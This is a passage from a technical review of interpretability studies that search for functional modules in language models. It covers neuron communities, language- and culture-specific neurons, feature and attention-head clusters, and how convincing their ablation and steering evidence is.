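The "an" community also seems specific, since 99.7% of the 20,339 held-out prompts it passed ended in the article "an". But this is weaker evidence of separability than it sounds, because a pass requires the six neurons to be sufficient as well as necessary. If they also mattered for other prompts, but only in combination with other neurons in the same layers, the community would fail on those prompts and the count would exclude them. A damage matrix would include the harm that removing the six neurons causes on those prompts.

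### What the communities do

The search produced thousands of communities, many with fewer than ten neurons in two or three layers and some spread over about 15 layers. A few examples show the range:

- Nine neurons in nine layers choose between "is" and "are" after "there". Without them, the model continues "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" with "is".
- Eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 contribute to addition. Asked in effect to subtract 40 from 43 in a report of case numbers, the model answers "four" instead of "three" without them.
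- Forty-two neurons in layers 18 to 21 contribute to multiplication and division, including conversions between kilometres and miles.
- Two neurons in layer 29 hold down the word "fractions". In one prompt about giving, removing them raised its probability from 21% to 74%.

Shilov and colleagues had a language model classify the 5,281 communities that came from $\gamma=256$ and passed on at least ten prompts. The second column of figures gives each class's share of the prompts that these communities covered.

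| Class | Share of communities | Share of covered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing a particular token | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topic | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing part of a word | 8.0% | 6.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

The paper concedes that some labels may be wrong or too broad. Overall, though, most communities do small jobs in choosing the next token, rather than handling a whole subject or language such as mathematics, law or French. Those that promote the vocabulary of a subject cover only 3% of the prompts. The method favors this result to some extent, because it scores neurons only at the last position and by their influence on a single next token. It would miss a group that gathers information about a subject earlier in the text.

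### What 10.3% coverage means

Shilov and colleagues call a prompt "explained" if a community passes all three tests on it in at least one layer. In that layer, the community accounts for most of the feed-forward neurons' contribution to the prediction, but not for the whole prediction.

By this standard, communities explained 10.3% of held-out prompts. Coverage was 8.7% when a single community had to pass in at least four layers at once, and 3.3% when it had to pass in at least twelve. When communities were limited to 16 neurons, 6.7% of prompts still had at least one layer explained. A few communities were useful for many prompts, and the ten best at $\gamma=256$ together covered about 1.5% of prompts.

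One possible explanation for the unexplained 90% is that most of the computation isn't sparse in neurons. It may involve too many neurons at once to fit into a group of 128, or features that superposition spreads across much of a layer. Shilov and colleagues speculate that training concentrates a function in a few neurons only when the function is common and requires a precise answer, as in grammar or closing a bracket. They didn't test this, and their method also finds common functions more easily.

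The other reading is that the communities exist but the search failed to find them. The prompts may contain too few examples of a behaviour, the gradient may be a poor estimate of the neurons' effects, or the clustering may separate neurons that work together. Pooling resolutions raised the figure from 5.7% to 10.3%, which shows that a single clustering misses a lot, but further resolutions added almost nothing. More data of the same kind might not add much either, since a separate experiment at about a tenth of the scale reached 9.9%, although on a different set of prompts. The most promising changes are probably to allow overlapping communities within one clustering and to include neurons at earlier tokens.

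Some of the unexplained prompts may fit neither reading. If removing all the feed-forward neurons in the tested layers barely changes a prediction, no community of those neurons can pass the test for that prompt, however good the search is. The prediction may depend on attention or other layers instead. So 10.3% is neither an upper limit on the model's modularity nor an estimate of it.

### Sorting every neuron and every text by topic

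In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) present ULCMOD, a method that assigns each feed-forward neuron in a model and each input text to exactly one module. Each module is thus a set of neurons paired with a set of texts, and the topic of the texts suggests what the neurons do.

They applied ULCMOD to three Qwen2.5 models, using 7,000 texts from seven categories such as coding, translation and ethics. For each neuron and text, they averaged the neuron's absolute activation over the tokens. They then standardised each neuron's averages across the texts, which is another correction for popularity. Suppose half the texts are poems and half are programs. A neuron that averages 10 on every poem and 12 on every program gets standardised values of −1 and 1, and so does a neuron that averages 0 and 0.2. The correction stops strongly active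 neurons from dominating, but it also gives a tiny variation as much weight as a large one.

Write $A_{ij}$ for the standardised activation of neuron $i$ on text $j$, and $U_k$ and $S_k$ for the neurons and texts in module $k$. With $K$ modules, ULCMOD maximises

$$\frac{\sum_k\sum_{i\in U_k,\,j\in S_k}A_{ij}}{\sum_k|U_k||S_k|}\;\times\;\frac{K}{\sum_k \frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

The first factor is the average activation of neurons on texts in their own module. The second is a balance score that heavily penalises small modules. Dividing 100 neurons and 100 texts into two equal modules gives a balance of 2,500, while putting 99 of each in one module and one of each in the other gives about 2. The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering and moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest value. It then does the same with the texts, and repeats both steps until nothing moves.

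Part of the table below compares ULCMOD with k-means clustering of the neurons in Qwen2.5-7B. The last two columns show how well a simple linear classifier predicted a new text's category from only the average activation of each module. Guessing would be right 14% of the time.

| Modules | Average activation: k-means | Average activation: ULCMOD | Balance in millions: k-means | Balance in millions: ULCMOD | Classifier accuracy: k-means | Classifier accuracy: ULCMOD |
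|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 74.1 | 145.2 | 51% | 60% |
| 10 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 20.6 | 35.9 | 71% | 75% |
| 20 | 0.90 | 1.01 | 0.5 | 8.9 | 79% | 82% |

ULCMOD's lead on its own objective comes mostly from balance, especially with 20 modules. The model has 28 layers of 18,944 neurons, so with 7,000 texts and five modules the balance score can't exceed 148.5 million. ULCMOD reached 145.2 million, which means its modules are close to equal in size. The objective requires this, so it isn't a discovery about the model. There is no reason to expect programming and ethics to need the same number of neurons.

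The method also takes the number of modules, $K$, as an input. Yu and colleagues found modules for programming, mathematics and writing whether they asked for 10, 15 or 20. In the 3-billion-parameter model, they found a programming module at $K=10$ and narrower ones in its place at $K=20$, such as one for analysing and debugging code. They take this as a sign of hierarchy. Their evidence consists of plots of the neurons, along with labels that a language model wrote after reading the texts that most activated each module. In a five-module example, some labels, such as "Short, Direct Queries", describe the form of the request more than a skill.

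The paper reports no ablations. It includes a grid of each neuron set's average activation on each text set. The high values on the diagonal make it resemble a damage matrix, but average activation is the quantity that the algorithm maximised. The classifier is a fairer test because it uses held-out texts, but it measures selectivity and isn't compared with a random partition. Averages over random sets of neurons could also reveal a text's category to some extent if, say, code activates the network more strongly than poetry. Activation alone did badly in Shilov and colleagues' causal tests, so ULCMOD's groups are still only candidate functional modules.

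### Features that fire on the same tokens

Another option is to group sparse-autoencoder features instead of neurons, although it isn't settled whether features are the better choice. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, built groups of features in Gemma 2 2B. They used existing autoencoders, with 16,384 features per layer, for the vectors that pass from one block to the next. Their method works on one prompt at a time:

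1. In each layer, keep every feature that is among the five most active at any token.
2. Link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens have a correlation above 0.9.
3. Drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in a large body of text.
4. Treat each connected set of the remaining features as a component.

The third step is a crude correction for how common some features are. It may also discard something important, since ablating the common features made the model's output incoherent.

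A correlation above 0.9 is easier to reach than it seems, because each prompt is short and the features are sparse. If one feature's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 0, 5, 0 and another's are 0, 0, 0, 2, 0, their correlation is exactly 1. Any two features that fire only on the word "China" will pass this threshold. Because each block adds to the vector it receives, a chain of such features through the layers may be one piece of information that the model carries forward, rather than many parts that cooperate.

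Each prompt combined a concept with a relation, such as China with its capital city. The three tasks covered facts about 10 countries, translations of 11 words and changes to 8 verbs. Usually two or three components per prompt affected the output far more than the others. The components were formed without naming a function, but Deng and colleagues then chose or combined them by hand to represent each concept and relation, using rules that differed between tasks.

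The ablations on country facts separated the two kinds of information well. The intact model completed a prompt about China's capital with "Beijing" at 97% probability. Without the China component, its top answers were Madrid, Warsaw and Rome, which are capitals of other countries. The researchers also steered the model by ablating the component for the concept in the prompt and amplifying the component for a different concept. When asked for China's language with the Nigeria component amplified, the model answered "English". The table gives the share of such attempts that succeeded.

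| Task | Changing the concept | Changing the relation | Changing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb changes | 48% | 23% | 19% |

On country facts, using only the single most influential feature for each concept and relation gave 83%, 83% and 75%, so using groups does help. Results for country facts in the larger Gemma 2 9B were similar, at 93%, 97% and 92%. Steering doesn't test whether a component is necessary, though, because amplifying a component inserts information. A direction that can push the model towards Nigeria may not be the only place where the intact model represents Nigeria.

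Deng and colleagues also measured accuracy after ablation across the three tasks, which is close to a damage matrix. Within the same task, they excluded prompts that matched the ablated concept and relation, so accuracy would be 100% everywhere if the components were perfectly specific.

| Components removed | Country facts | Word translation | Verb changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
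| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb changes | 73% | 64% | 63% |

The first two rows are good evidence of specificity, with small losses where both tasks involve languages. The third row is poor evidence because removing verb components damaged country facts almost as much as it damaged other verb prompts. The table has no row for random sets with the same number of features, so it's unclear whether these components contain generally important features or whether removing any set of that size would do as much damage. The successes also involve narrow pieces of knowledge that a word in the prompt names directly.

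### Attention heads that focus together

Co-activation can also suggest groups of attention heads. In *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, Xu (2026) clustered heads and then ablated the clusters to test whether these statistical groups affect the model's behavior. The study used two dense models, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, and one mixture-of-experts model, OLMoE-1B-7B.

The clustering follows a recipe from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which groups autoencoder features with an Ising model, a tool from the physics of magnets. Let $s_i$ be 1 if unit $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't. The model assigns each pattern of activity a probability

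$$p(s)\propto\exp\left(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\right)$$

The $h_i$ terms account for how often each unit is active, and $J_{ij}$ measures the direct link between two units given all the others. If A and B are both active only because C is, they will be correlated, but a well-fitted $J_{AB}$ will be near zero.

For each of 2,000 texts, Xu took the largest attention weight that a head gives to any token and called the head active if this weight was above the head's own median. Every head is then active on half the texts, which removes differences in how often heads are active. Xu then fitted the couplings $J_{ij}$, clustered the heads by the absolute size of these couplings, and picked one candidate cluster per test. Labels from an earlier classification of the heads, by the kind of token each attends to, helped to choose the number of clusters and the candidate, so this procedure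 also relied partly on named functions.

Xu then zeroed the candidate's heads and compared the damage with that from zeroing five random sets of the same size. The synthetic texts are sequences that require copying an earlier pattern. Positive numbers mean the loss rose.

| Model and texts | Heads removed | Change in loss, community | Change in loss, random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 |
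| Pythia, synthetic | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 |
| OLMoE, natural, similar routing | 22 | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 |
| OLMoE, other natural texts | 22 | −1.25 | −0.20 ± 0.07 |

Xu counts all four tests on dense models as passes, one of them weak. The clearest is OLMo on natural text, where accuracy fell from 27.8% to 10.4%. The synthetic results are weaker evidence because the models could hardly do the task before the ablation. OLMo's accuracy was only 1% at that point, and its loss of 9.5 was not far below the 10.8 it would get by spreading probability evenly over 50,000 tokens.

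Pythia's result on natural text depends on the measure. The loss rose by only 0.05, but the correct token's score, before the model converts scores into probabilities, fell by 3.0. Xu concludes that the heads matter and that later parts of the network partly make up for them, and recommends this score as the main measure of damage. But subtracting 3 from every token's score would leave all the probabilities unchanged, and since the loss barely rose, the competing scores must have fallen by nearly as much on average. The drop in accuracy from 27.9% to 21.1% is better evidence that the heads matter.

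The random control is also weak. For natural text, the protocol draws random heads from anywhere in the model, while the communities lie in the first few layers. If early heads are generally more important, a community could beat this control without being a meaningful group. None of the tests measures damage to a second function, so they can show that a community is important but not that it is separable.

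In OLMoE, clustering succeeded statistically but failed causally. On natural text, its clusters at first had almost no relation to the earlier labels. Their adjusted Rand index was 0.006, on a scale where about 0 means chance agreement between two groupings and 1 means the groupings are identical. Xu suspected that different routing patterns were hiding the structure, so he sorted the texts into four sets by which experts the model used and clustered the heads separately for each set. The best set, with 637 texts, reached 0.191. When the texts were instead divided randomly into four sets, the best set's score averaged 0.085 over ten divisions and never exceeded 0.151, so the improvement was unlikely to be luck.

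Yet removing the community found in that set lowered the loss, and lowered it even more on the other texts, so these heads were making predictions worse on average. Only 2 of the 22 heads had a label from the earlier classification, so the community that Xu ablated contributed little to the agreement with the labels. A different candidate might have passed, but the result shows that a significant clustering score for a whole network doesn't validate any particular cluster.

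A head's attention pattern can be misleading in the same way. After about a billion tokens of training, a set of Pythia heads already attended very selectively to the previous token, but removing them led to a lower loss than removing random heads. After two billion tokens, the OLMo heads that would later specialise in the first token of a text did not yet favour it. Removing them still reduced accuracy much more than removing random heads did, but it had no larger effect on the loss.

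## Selecting the neurons of a language

Languages are a good test case for methods that start from a named function. Labelled text is plentiful, translations keep the content fixed while the language changes, and a simple classifier can tell which language a model has answered in. The main dispute is whether language neurons carry a model's competence in, say, French, including its grammar and meaning, or only select the French words that express the result of a computation shared by all languages.

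### How often a neuron fires in each language

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which most later studies either use or criticise. They ran 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language through a model and recorded the share of tokens on which each neuron fired. In a gated layer, they counted a neuron as firing if its gate value was above zero. If $p_k$ is a neuron's firing rate in language $k$, its score is

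$$\mathrm{LAPE}=-\sum_k p'_k\ln p'_k,\qquad p'_k=\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Suppose a neuron fires on 60% of French tokens, 2% of English tokens and 2% of Chinese tokens. The rates sum to 0.64, so the normalised values are 0.9375, 0.03125 and 0.03125, and the entropy is about 0.28 nats. A neuron that fires equally often in all three languages has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.10 nats. Tang and colleagues selected the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

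Normalising removes the overall firing rate, so a neuron with rates of 0.6%, 0.02% and 0.02% also scores 0.28. To exclude neurons that rarely fire, Tang and colleagues required a firing rate in at least one language above the 95th percentile of all firing rates. This threshold was 0.515 in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which used 0.554 for Llama 3.1 8B, warns that LAPE depends heavily on its thresholds.

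The score also depends on which languages are compared. If the neuron in the example also fires on 60% of Portuguese tokens, adding Portuguese raises its score from 0.28 to 0.84, and it may no longer count as a French neuron.

LAPE misses neurons that rarely fire on one language but often fire on the others. With seven languages, a neuron that fires on 60% of tokens in six of them and 2% in the seventh scores 1.82, close to the maximum of 1.95, and LAPE selects only neurons with low scores. It also ignores differences below zero, so a neuron whose gate output is −0.2 on French and −0.05 on everything else counts as never firing. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) compares a neuron's full range of activations between each pair of languages. Ablating the neurons selected this way did up to 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the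 target language, without harming the others.

### The original ablations

Tang and colleagues zeroed each language's neurons and measured the change in perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the average negative log-likelihood. In Llama 2 and several other models, most of the increase in perplexity was in the language whose neurons they had zeroed. Chinese and Japanese were an exception, since they shared about a quarter of their neurons. Selecting neurons by average activation instead of firing rate separated the languages less clearly.

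The separation was also less clear when the model had to write answers. Tang and colleagues translated open questions into six languages and had GPT-4 grade the largest Llama 2's answers from 1 to 10. The table shows four of the languages.

| Neurons zeroed | Chinese | French | Spanish | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 4.19 | 3.51 | 2.86 |
| Random | 4.18 | 4.22 | 3.35 | 2.99 |
| Chinese | 2.46 | 3.56 | 2.96 | 2.31 |
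| French | 3.69 | 2.50 | 2.29 | 2.76 |
| Spanish | 3.51 | 2.57 | 2.01 | 2.56 |
| Japanese | 3.21 | 3.69 | 3.07 | 1.84 |

Removing the Spanish neurons worsened performance in French nearly as much as removing the French neurons did. Across all six languages, removing a language's own neurons worsened performance in that language by an average of 1.38 points relative to the random row, while removing another language's neurons worsened it by 0.62. The ratio is about 2.2, so the groups are selective but far from cleanly separable on this measure. There is only one random row, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

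The language neurons were concentrated at the two ends of the network. The second of the model's 80 layers had about 7,000 of them, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four had over 1,000 each. Translations of the same text had the most similar internal vectors in the middle layers. Tang and colleagues concluded that early layers map each language into a shared space and late layers map the result back into that language's vocabulary.

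### Steering the output language

In *On the Multilingual Ability of Decoder-based Pre-trained Language Models*, Kojima, Okimura and colleagues (2024) selected neurons by average precision, the measure Zhang and colleagues used for T5's experts. For each neuron, they ranked 3,000 texts in six languages by the neuron's average activation and calculated how consistently this ranked texts in the target language above the rest. For each language, they took the 1,000 neurons with the highest scores and the 1,000 with the lowest. The low-scoring group includes neurons that are less active in the target language than in the others, which LAPE tends to miss.

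These neurons also lay mostly in the first and last few layers. In XGLM-564M, one of the smaller models, any two languages shared between 21 and 93 of their 2,000 neurons, or less than 5%. This is still more than the 18 or so that two random sets of 2,000 would share out of the model's 221,184 units.

Kojima and colleagues then fixed each selected neuron at its median value for the target language and let the models generate text 100 times without a prompt. The table gives the share of texts in the target language, averaged over the six languages.

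| Model | No change | Highest-scoring neurons only | Lowest-scoring neurons only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGLM-564M | 9% | 80% | 39% | 88% |
| BLOOM-1.7B | 12% | 55% | 60% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B | 15% | 15% | 21% | 36% |

The method worked well on XGLM and BLOOM, which are multilingual by design, and much less well on Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. Fixing both groups of neurons worked best in all three models, so the neurons that are normally less active in a language matter too.

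A model can produce text in a language without using the language well. One sample from XGLM with its Spanish neurons fixed is a repetitive list of South American countries. In a better demonstration, Llama 2 7B was asked to translate a sentence about Machu Picchu into "a target language", which the prompt didn't name. The unmodified model repeated the English sentence. With its German, French or Spanish neurons fixed, it produced a reasonable translation into that language. The prompt supplied the sentence's meaning, so the neurons only had to determine the output language.

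Tang and colleagues used steering to correct a common fault in which a model answers in the wrong language. When they raised the Indonesian neurons to their average activation on Indonesian text, the largest Llama 2 answered 99% of Indonesian questions in Indonesian, up from 40%. The graded quality of the answers barely changed, from 4.16 to 4.28.

### When zero doesn't remove a language

*Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) applied LAPE to 21 languages in the newer models Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B and two sizes of the multilingual Aya Expanse. Related languages shared many neurons. In Llama 3.1, Swedish and Danish had 290 in common out of roughly 400 each. Across the models, the language neurons lay mostly in the later layers, with only a few near the input. Armstrong and colleagues, whose damage matrices cover English, code, Spanish and Chinese, also found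 language neurons mainly in the final layers of instruction-tuned models.

Gurgurov and colleagues change the language of an answer by adding each target-language neuron's average activation on text in that language to its current activation, instead of overwriting it. They asked Llama 3.1 six simple questions, such as "What is your name?", in one language and tried to make it answer in another. Using the 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE scores, adding worked 43% of the time and overwriting 33%. Also zeroing the neurons of the question's language raised these figures to 55% and 43%. Removing language neurons therefore does have an effect, at least when the model is also pushed towards another language.

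Switching neurons off had a much weaker effect on its own. Gurgurov and colleagues gave the models 70 English questions and switched off the neurons of widely used languages, one language after another. Setting the neurons to zero didn't have the effect they wanted in Llama 3.1, so they used −1. In Mistral Nemo, values from 0 to −2 didn't work either, so they used −2.5. With its English neurons at −1, Llama 3.1 gave some answers in Spanish, French or Russian instead. As they switched off more languages, it began answering in others such as Arabic and Chinese, but it still gave some answers in English, Spanish and French.

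These negative values change what the experiment can establish. Suppose an English neuron has a gate output of 0.5 on English text and 0 on other languages. On the earlier dose scale, setting it to zero is a dose of −1, which makes the neuron behave as it would in another language. If the model still answers in English, it doesn't need that neuron's English signal. Setting the neuron to −1 is a dose of (−2 − 0.5)/0.5 = −5, which inserts a strong signal against English. If the experimenters changed the gate output, as their description suggests, neither −1 nor −2.5 could occur in normal use, because SiLU never falls below about −0.28.

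The experiment shows that these neurons can push a model away from English, but not that they are necessary for answering in English. LAPE selected only 61 to 151 English neurons in Llama 3.1, depending on the cutoff, and the rest of the network could still recognise the language of the question. Later layers may also have compensated.

### Choosing neurons by their effect

CRANE, the method that Le and Li propose, selects neurons by relevance instead of firing rate. Starting from the model's prediction, it passes a score backwards through the network, dividing it among the neurons so that the total stays the same in every layer. Each neuron thus gets one relevance value $R$ per text. For each language, CRANE then computes the kurtosis of these values,

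$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4},$$

where $\mu$ is their mean and $\sigma$ their standard deviation. It selects neurons with high kurtosis in the target language compared with the others.

High kurtosis means that a few values lie far from the rest. A neuron with a relevance of 1 on one text in a hundred and 0 on the others has a kurtosis of about 98, while one with a relevance of 1 on half the texts and 0 on the rest has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible. The method therefore tends to select neurons that are highly relevant on a few texts and may miss those that are consistently relevant to a language.

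Le and Li zero the selected neurons and score the result with a measure they call LangSpec-F1. If $\Delta$ is the accuracy lost on the target language, $\Delta'$ the largest loss on any other language, and $S$ the original accuracy on the target language, then

$$P=\frac{\Delta}{\Delta+\Delta'},\qquad R=\frac{\Delta}{S},\qquad \text{LangSpec-F1}=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Removing the Vietnamese group from Llama 2 7B lowered accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test by 14.9 points from 37.2%. The largest loss in any other language was 10.6 points, in English. That gives $P=0.58$, $R=0.40$ (here $R$ is recall, not relevance) and a score of 0.47. The English group scored 0.33. LAPE's groups and CRANE's Chinese group scored below random groups.

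The scores for English and Vietnamese are less impressive when compared with how far scores on each test could fall. All three tests offer four options per question, so guessing gives 25%.

| Neurons zeroed | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English (CRANE) | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Chinese (CRANE) | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Vietnamese (CRANE) | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
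| Vietnamese (LAPE) | 45.5% | 33.8% | 38.3% |
| Vietnamese (random control) | 44.9% | 32.7% | 36.0% |

Removing the English group of neurons took away about half of the model's margin over guessing in English, but about 70% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese. Only the Vietnamese group harmed its own language more than the others, and removing it still took away half the margin in English. Le and Li fairly describe the specialisation as "non-exclusive", but their results are better evidence that CRANE finds important neurons than that it finds neurons that can be separated by language.

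The comparison with LAPE is also limited because these tests require only a letter from A to D, so neurons that select Chinese words might not be needed. Open questions should be a fairer test, but removing LAPE's groups did little damage to Llama 2 7B there too. Without the Chinese neurons, its grades for Chinese answers rose from 2.37 to 2.67, whereas Tang and colleagues saw a large drop in the 70-billion-parameter model. The two results may not conflict, because the smaller model's grades were already so low that they had little room to fall.

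### Tests of cross-lingual transfer

If language neurons carried competence, strengthening them might help a model apply skills learned in English to languages with less training data. Mondal, Sen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Nemo in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025). They trained the models on English examples of two tasks and tested them in other languages. The tasks were XNLI, which is the same inference task as MNLI in many languages, and XQuAD, which consists of questions whose answers are phrases in a passage.

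Setting the activations of the target language's neurons to their average or to a high value didn't help consistently. With LAPE neurons in Llama 3.1, the best gains on XNLI were 0.2 points for Hindi and 0.4 for Urdu, while results for Vietnamese got worse. On XQuAD, setting the Chinese neurons to their average lowered the share of exactly correct answers from 56% to 10%. Mondal and colleagues also fine-tuned the attention layers along with just the language neurons in the feed-forward layers. Results barely changed, and training random neurons instead of the language neurons worked about as well.

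They report that zeroing the neurons raised perplexity without a corresponding drop in task performance, and conclude that zero may not really deactivate a neuron. Their figures for LAPE neurons support the first part of this on XNLI, but not on XQuAD:

| Model and language | XNLI, intact | XNLI, neurons zeroed | XQuAD, intact | XQuAD, neurons zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, Vietnamese | 80.5% | 79.8% | 41% | 32% |
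| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 75.0% | 74.4% | 38% | 23% |
| Mistral Nemo, Vietnamese | 80.5% | 79.2% | 39% | 13% |
| Mistral Nemo, Hindi | 76.1% | 74.9% | 38% | 22% |

The difference between the tasks may explain this pattern. Both require the model to understand text in the target language, but XNLI only requires choosing one of three labels, while XQuAD requires writing the answer in that language. Zeroing the neurons seems to disrupt the writing but leave much of the understanding intact. However, exact matching is a strict measure, and Mondal and colleagues didn't zero random neurons on these tasks for comparison.

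Gurgurov and colleagues report better results from adding activations, with gains of up to 10–20% for some pairs of languages and no change for many others. They hadn't trained the models on the tasks first, so there was more room to improve. On XNLI, Llama 3.1 started at 13% in Urdu, far below the 33% expected from guessing, probably because it often failed to give one of the permitted answers. Activating the neurons of almost any language improved results in Hindi and Urdu, so the gains in Urdu are unlikely to come from knowledge of Urdu.

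### Competence or choice of words

Writing the same language in a different script helps separate the two possibilities. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) converted text in Hindi, Chinese and other languages into Latin letters and ran LAPE again on Llama and Gemma models. A neuron that stores Hindi grammar should be selected for both versions, because the words and their order are the same. But of all the neurons selected for at least one version, typically less than 30% were selected for both. Hardly any of the neurons selected for the Latin-letter versions were English neurons, so the models weren't processing this text as English either.

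This can't be because the models don't understand Hindi in Latin letters, since the larger ones could translate it reasonably well. So they must be able to process Hindi without most of the neurons that LAPE selects for ordinary Hindi text. They could still have learned Hindi twice, once for each script, much as the network that Csordás and colleagues studied did with addition.

Shuffling the words within each sentence had much less effect on which neurons LAPE selected. For languages with distinctive scripts, such as Thai and Japanese, the selections before and after shuffling often overlapped by more than 70%. In Llama 3.2 1B, zeroing the neurons selected both before and after shuffling multiplied perplexity on Hindi by 2.79. Zeroing those selected only before shuffling multiplied it by 1.08, and zeroing random neurons multiplied it by 1.06. Most of the causal effect therefore came from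 neurons that respond to a language's characters or words regardless of order, which is hard to reconcile with a role in grammar.

The location of language neurons in newer models also fits the idea that they help choose words. Gurgurov and colleagues applied the final output step of Llama 3.1 to the vectors in earlier layers to see which words the model would produce if it stopped there. Words in the target language appeared mainly in layers 25 to 30 of 32, close to where language neurons are most concentrated. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) distinguishes neurons that move a text's representation into a shared space of meanings from neurons that move it out into a particular language. Most of the neurons that move it out were specific to a language, unlike most of those that move it in.

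In one example, Tang and colleagues asked the largest Llama 2, in simplified Chinese, to describe reaching the summit of Everest. Without its Chinese neurons, the model answered in a mixture of traditional characters and English, but still described a climber's excitement at the top.

Choosing words can't be all that language neurons do. The thousands in the second layer of Llama 2 are too early to be selecting output, and more likely help to recognise words or convert them into a shared form. Removing CRANE's Vietnamese group also destroyed performance on a reading test that required only a letter as the answer, so some neurons do seem necessary for understanding Vietnamese, but English depended on those neurons as well. The neurons most exclusive to a language seem to contribute mainly to its written form, while understanding it depends on neurons that other languages also use.

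### Separating culture from language

Text in a language also carries the proverbs, customs and values of the people who write it. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, tried to find neurons for this content. They collected 85.2 million tokens of text from six cultures, each associated with one language: English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. The text includes idioms, poems, and survey answers rewritten as statements, such as a German sentence saying that family is important in one's life.

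They applied LAPE's formula to this collection to find culture neurons, and to Wikipedia to find language neurons. They then removed each culture's language neurons from its culture neurons and called the rest "pure" culture neurons. For example, if neurons 1 to 10 are selected for Persian culture and neurons 6 to 15 for the Persian language, neurons 1 to 5 are pure. On average, 56.7% of culture neurons were pure.

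Zeroing only the pure neurons in Llama 3.1 8B had 76.3% of the effect on perplexity of zeroing all the culture neurons. Perplexity rose mostly for the matching culture, and zeroing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect.

But the random control doesn't show that the neurons respond to culture. The collection also contains dialects, slang and informal styles, which are rare in Wikipedia, so a neuron that responds to colloquial Persian could count as a pure Persian culture neuron. A neuron also counts as pure if it falls just inside the lowest 1% cutoff on the cultural texts and just outside it on Wikipedia, even if it responds to both in almost the same way. Comparing two ordinary samples of Persian might therefore also produce many "pure" neurons, but Namazifard and Galke didn't run that comparison.

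They also measured the damage only on their cultural collection, so their matrix has a column for each culture but none for culturally neutral text in the same language. If zeroing the pure Persian neurons harmed a Persian encyclopedia article on chemistry as much as it harmed Persian proverbs, the neurons would be specific to the language rather than the culture. A stronger test would also include English texts about Persian customs, to vary the language while holding the culture fixed.

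## Selecting the neurons of a subject or a kind of reasoning

Neurons that prefer one language are fairly easy to find because two languages differ in almost every token, but English questions about biology and law share most of their words and grammar. Separate groups of neurons for these subjects, or for kinds of reasoning such as arithmetic and judging other people's feelings, would mean that models' modularity goes well beyond the words they read and write. Two studies from August 2026 seem to disagree about whether such groups exist. Armstrong and colleagues found no separable groups for academic subjects, whereas Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, found largely distinct groups for language and three kinds of reasoning.

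### Academic subjects

Armstrong and colleagues rank neurons by how their activity is divided among domains. If $M_{d,n}$ is neuron $n$'s average absolute activation over all the tokens of the texts in domain $d$, its share for that domain is

$$\frac{M_{d,n}}{\sum_{d'}M_{d',n}}$$

A neuron that is equally active in all four domains has 25% of its activity in each. The search is for neurons with more than 60% of their activity in one domain, which makes them more than 4.5 times as active there as they are on average in the other three.

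The four subject domains were quantitative reasoning, biomedicine, humanities and social sciences, and elementary science. The models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, which together have 939,008 feed-forward neurons. No neuron had a share above 60%, and at least 99% of the neurons in each model had a share below 39%. Yet a linear classifier predicted a question's subject from the models' activations with over 85% accuracy.

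These two findings are compatible, because a classifier can add up slight preferences across many neurons. All the elementary science questions, over 40% of the total, came from test sets that weren't used for the other questions, so the classifier may also have been helped by differences in test style.

Averaging over tokens also makes selective neurons hard to see. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 2 on biological terms and 0.1 on everything else, and one token in 20 of a biology question is such a term. Its average is 0.195 on biology and 0.1 on each of the other subjects, so its share for biology is only 39%, even though it responds strongly only to biological terms. Averaging doesn't hide a neuron that is selective for Chinese in this way, since nearly every token of a Chinese text is Chinese.

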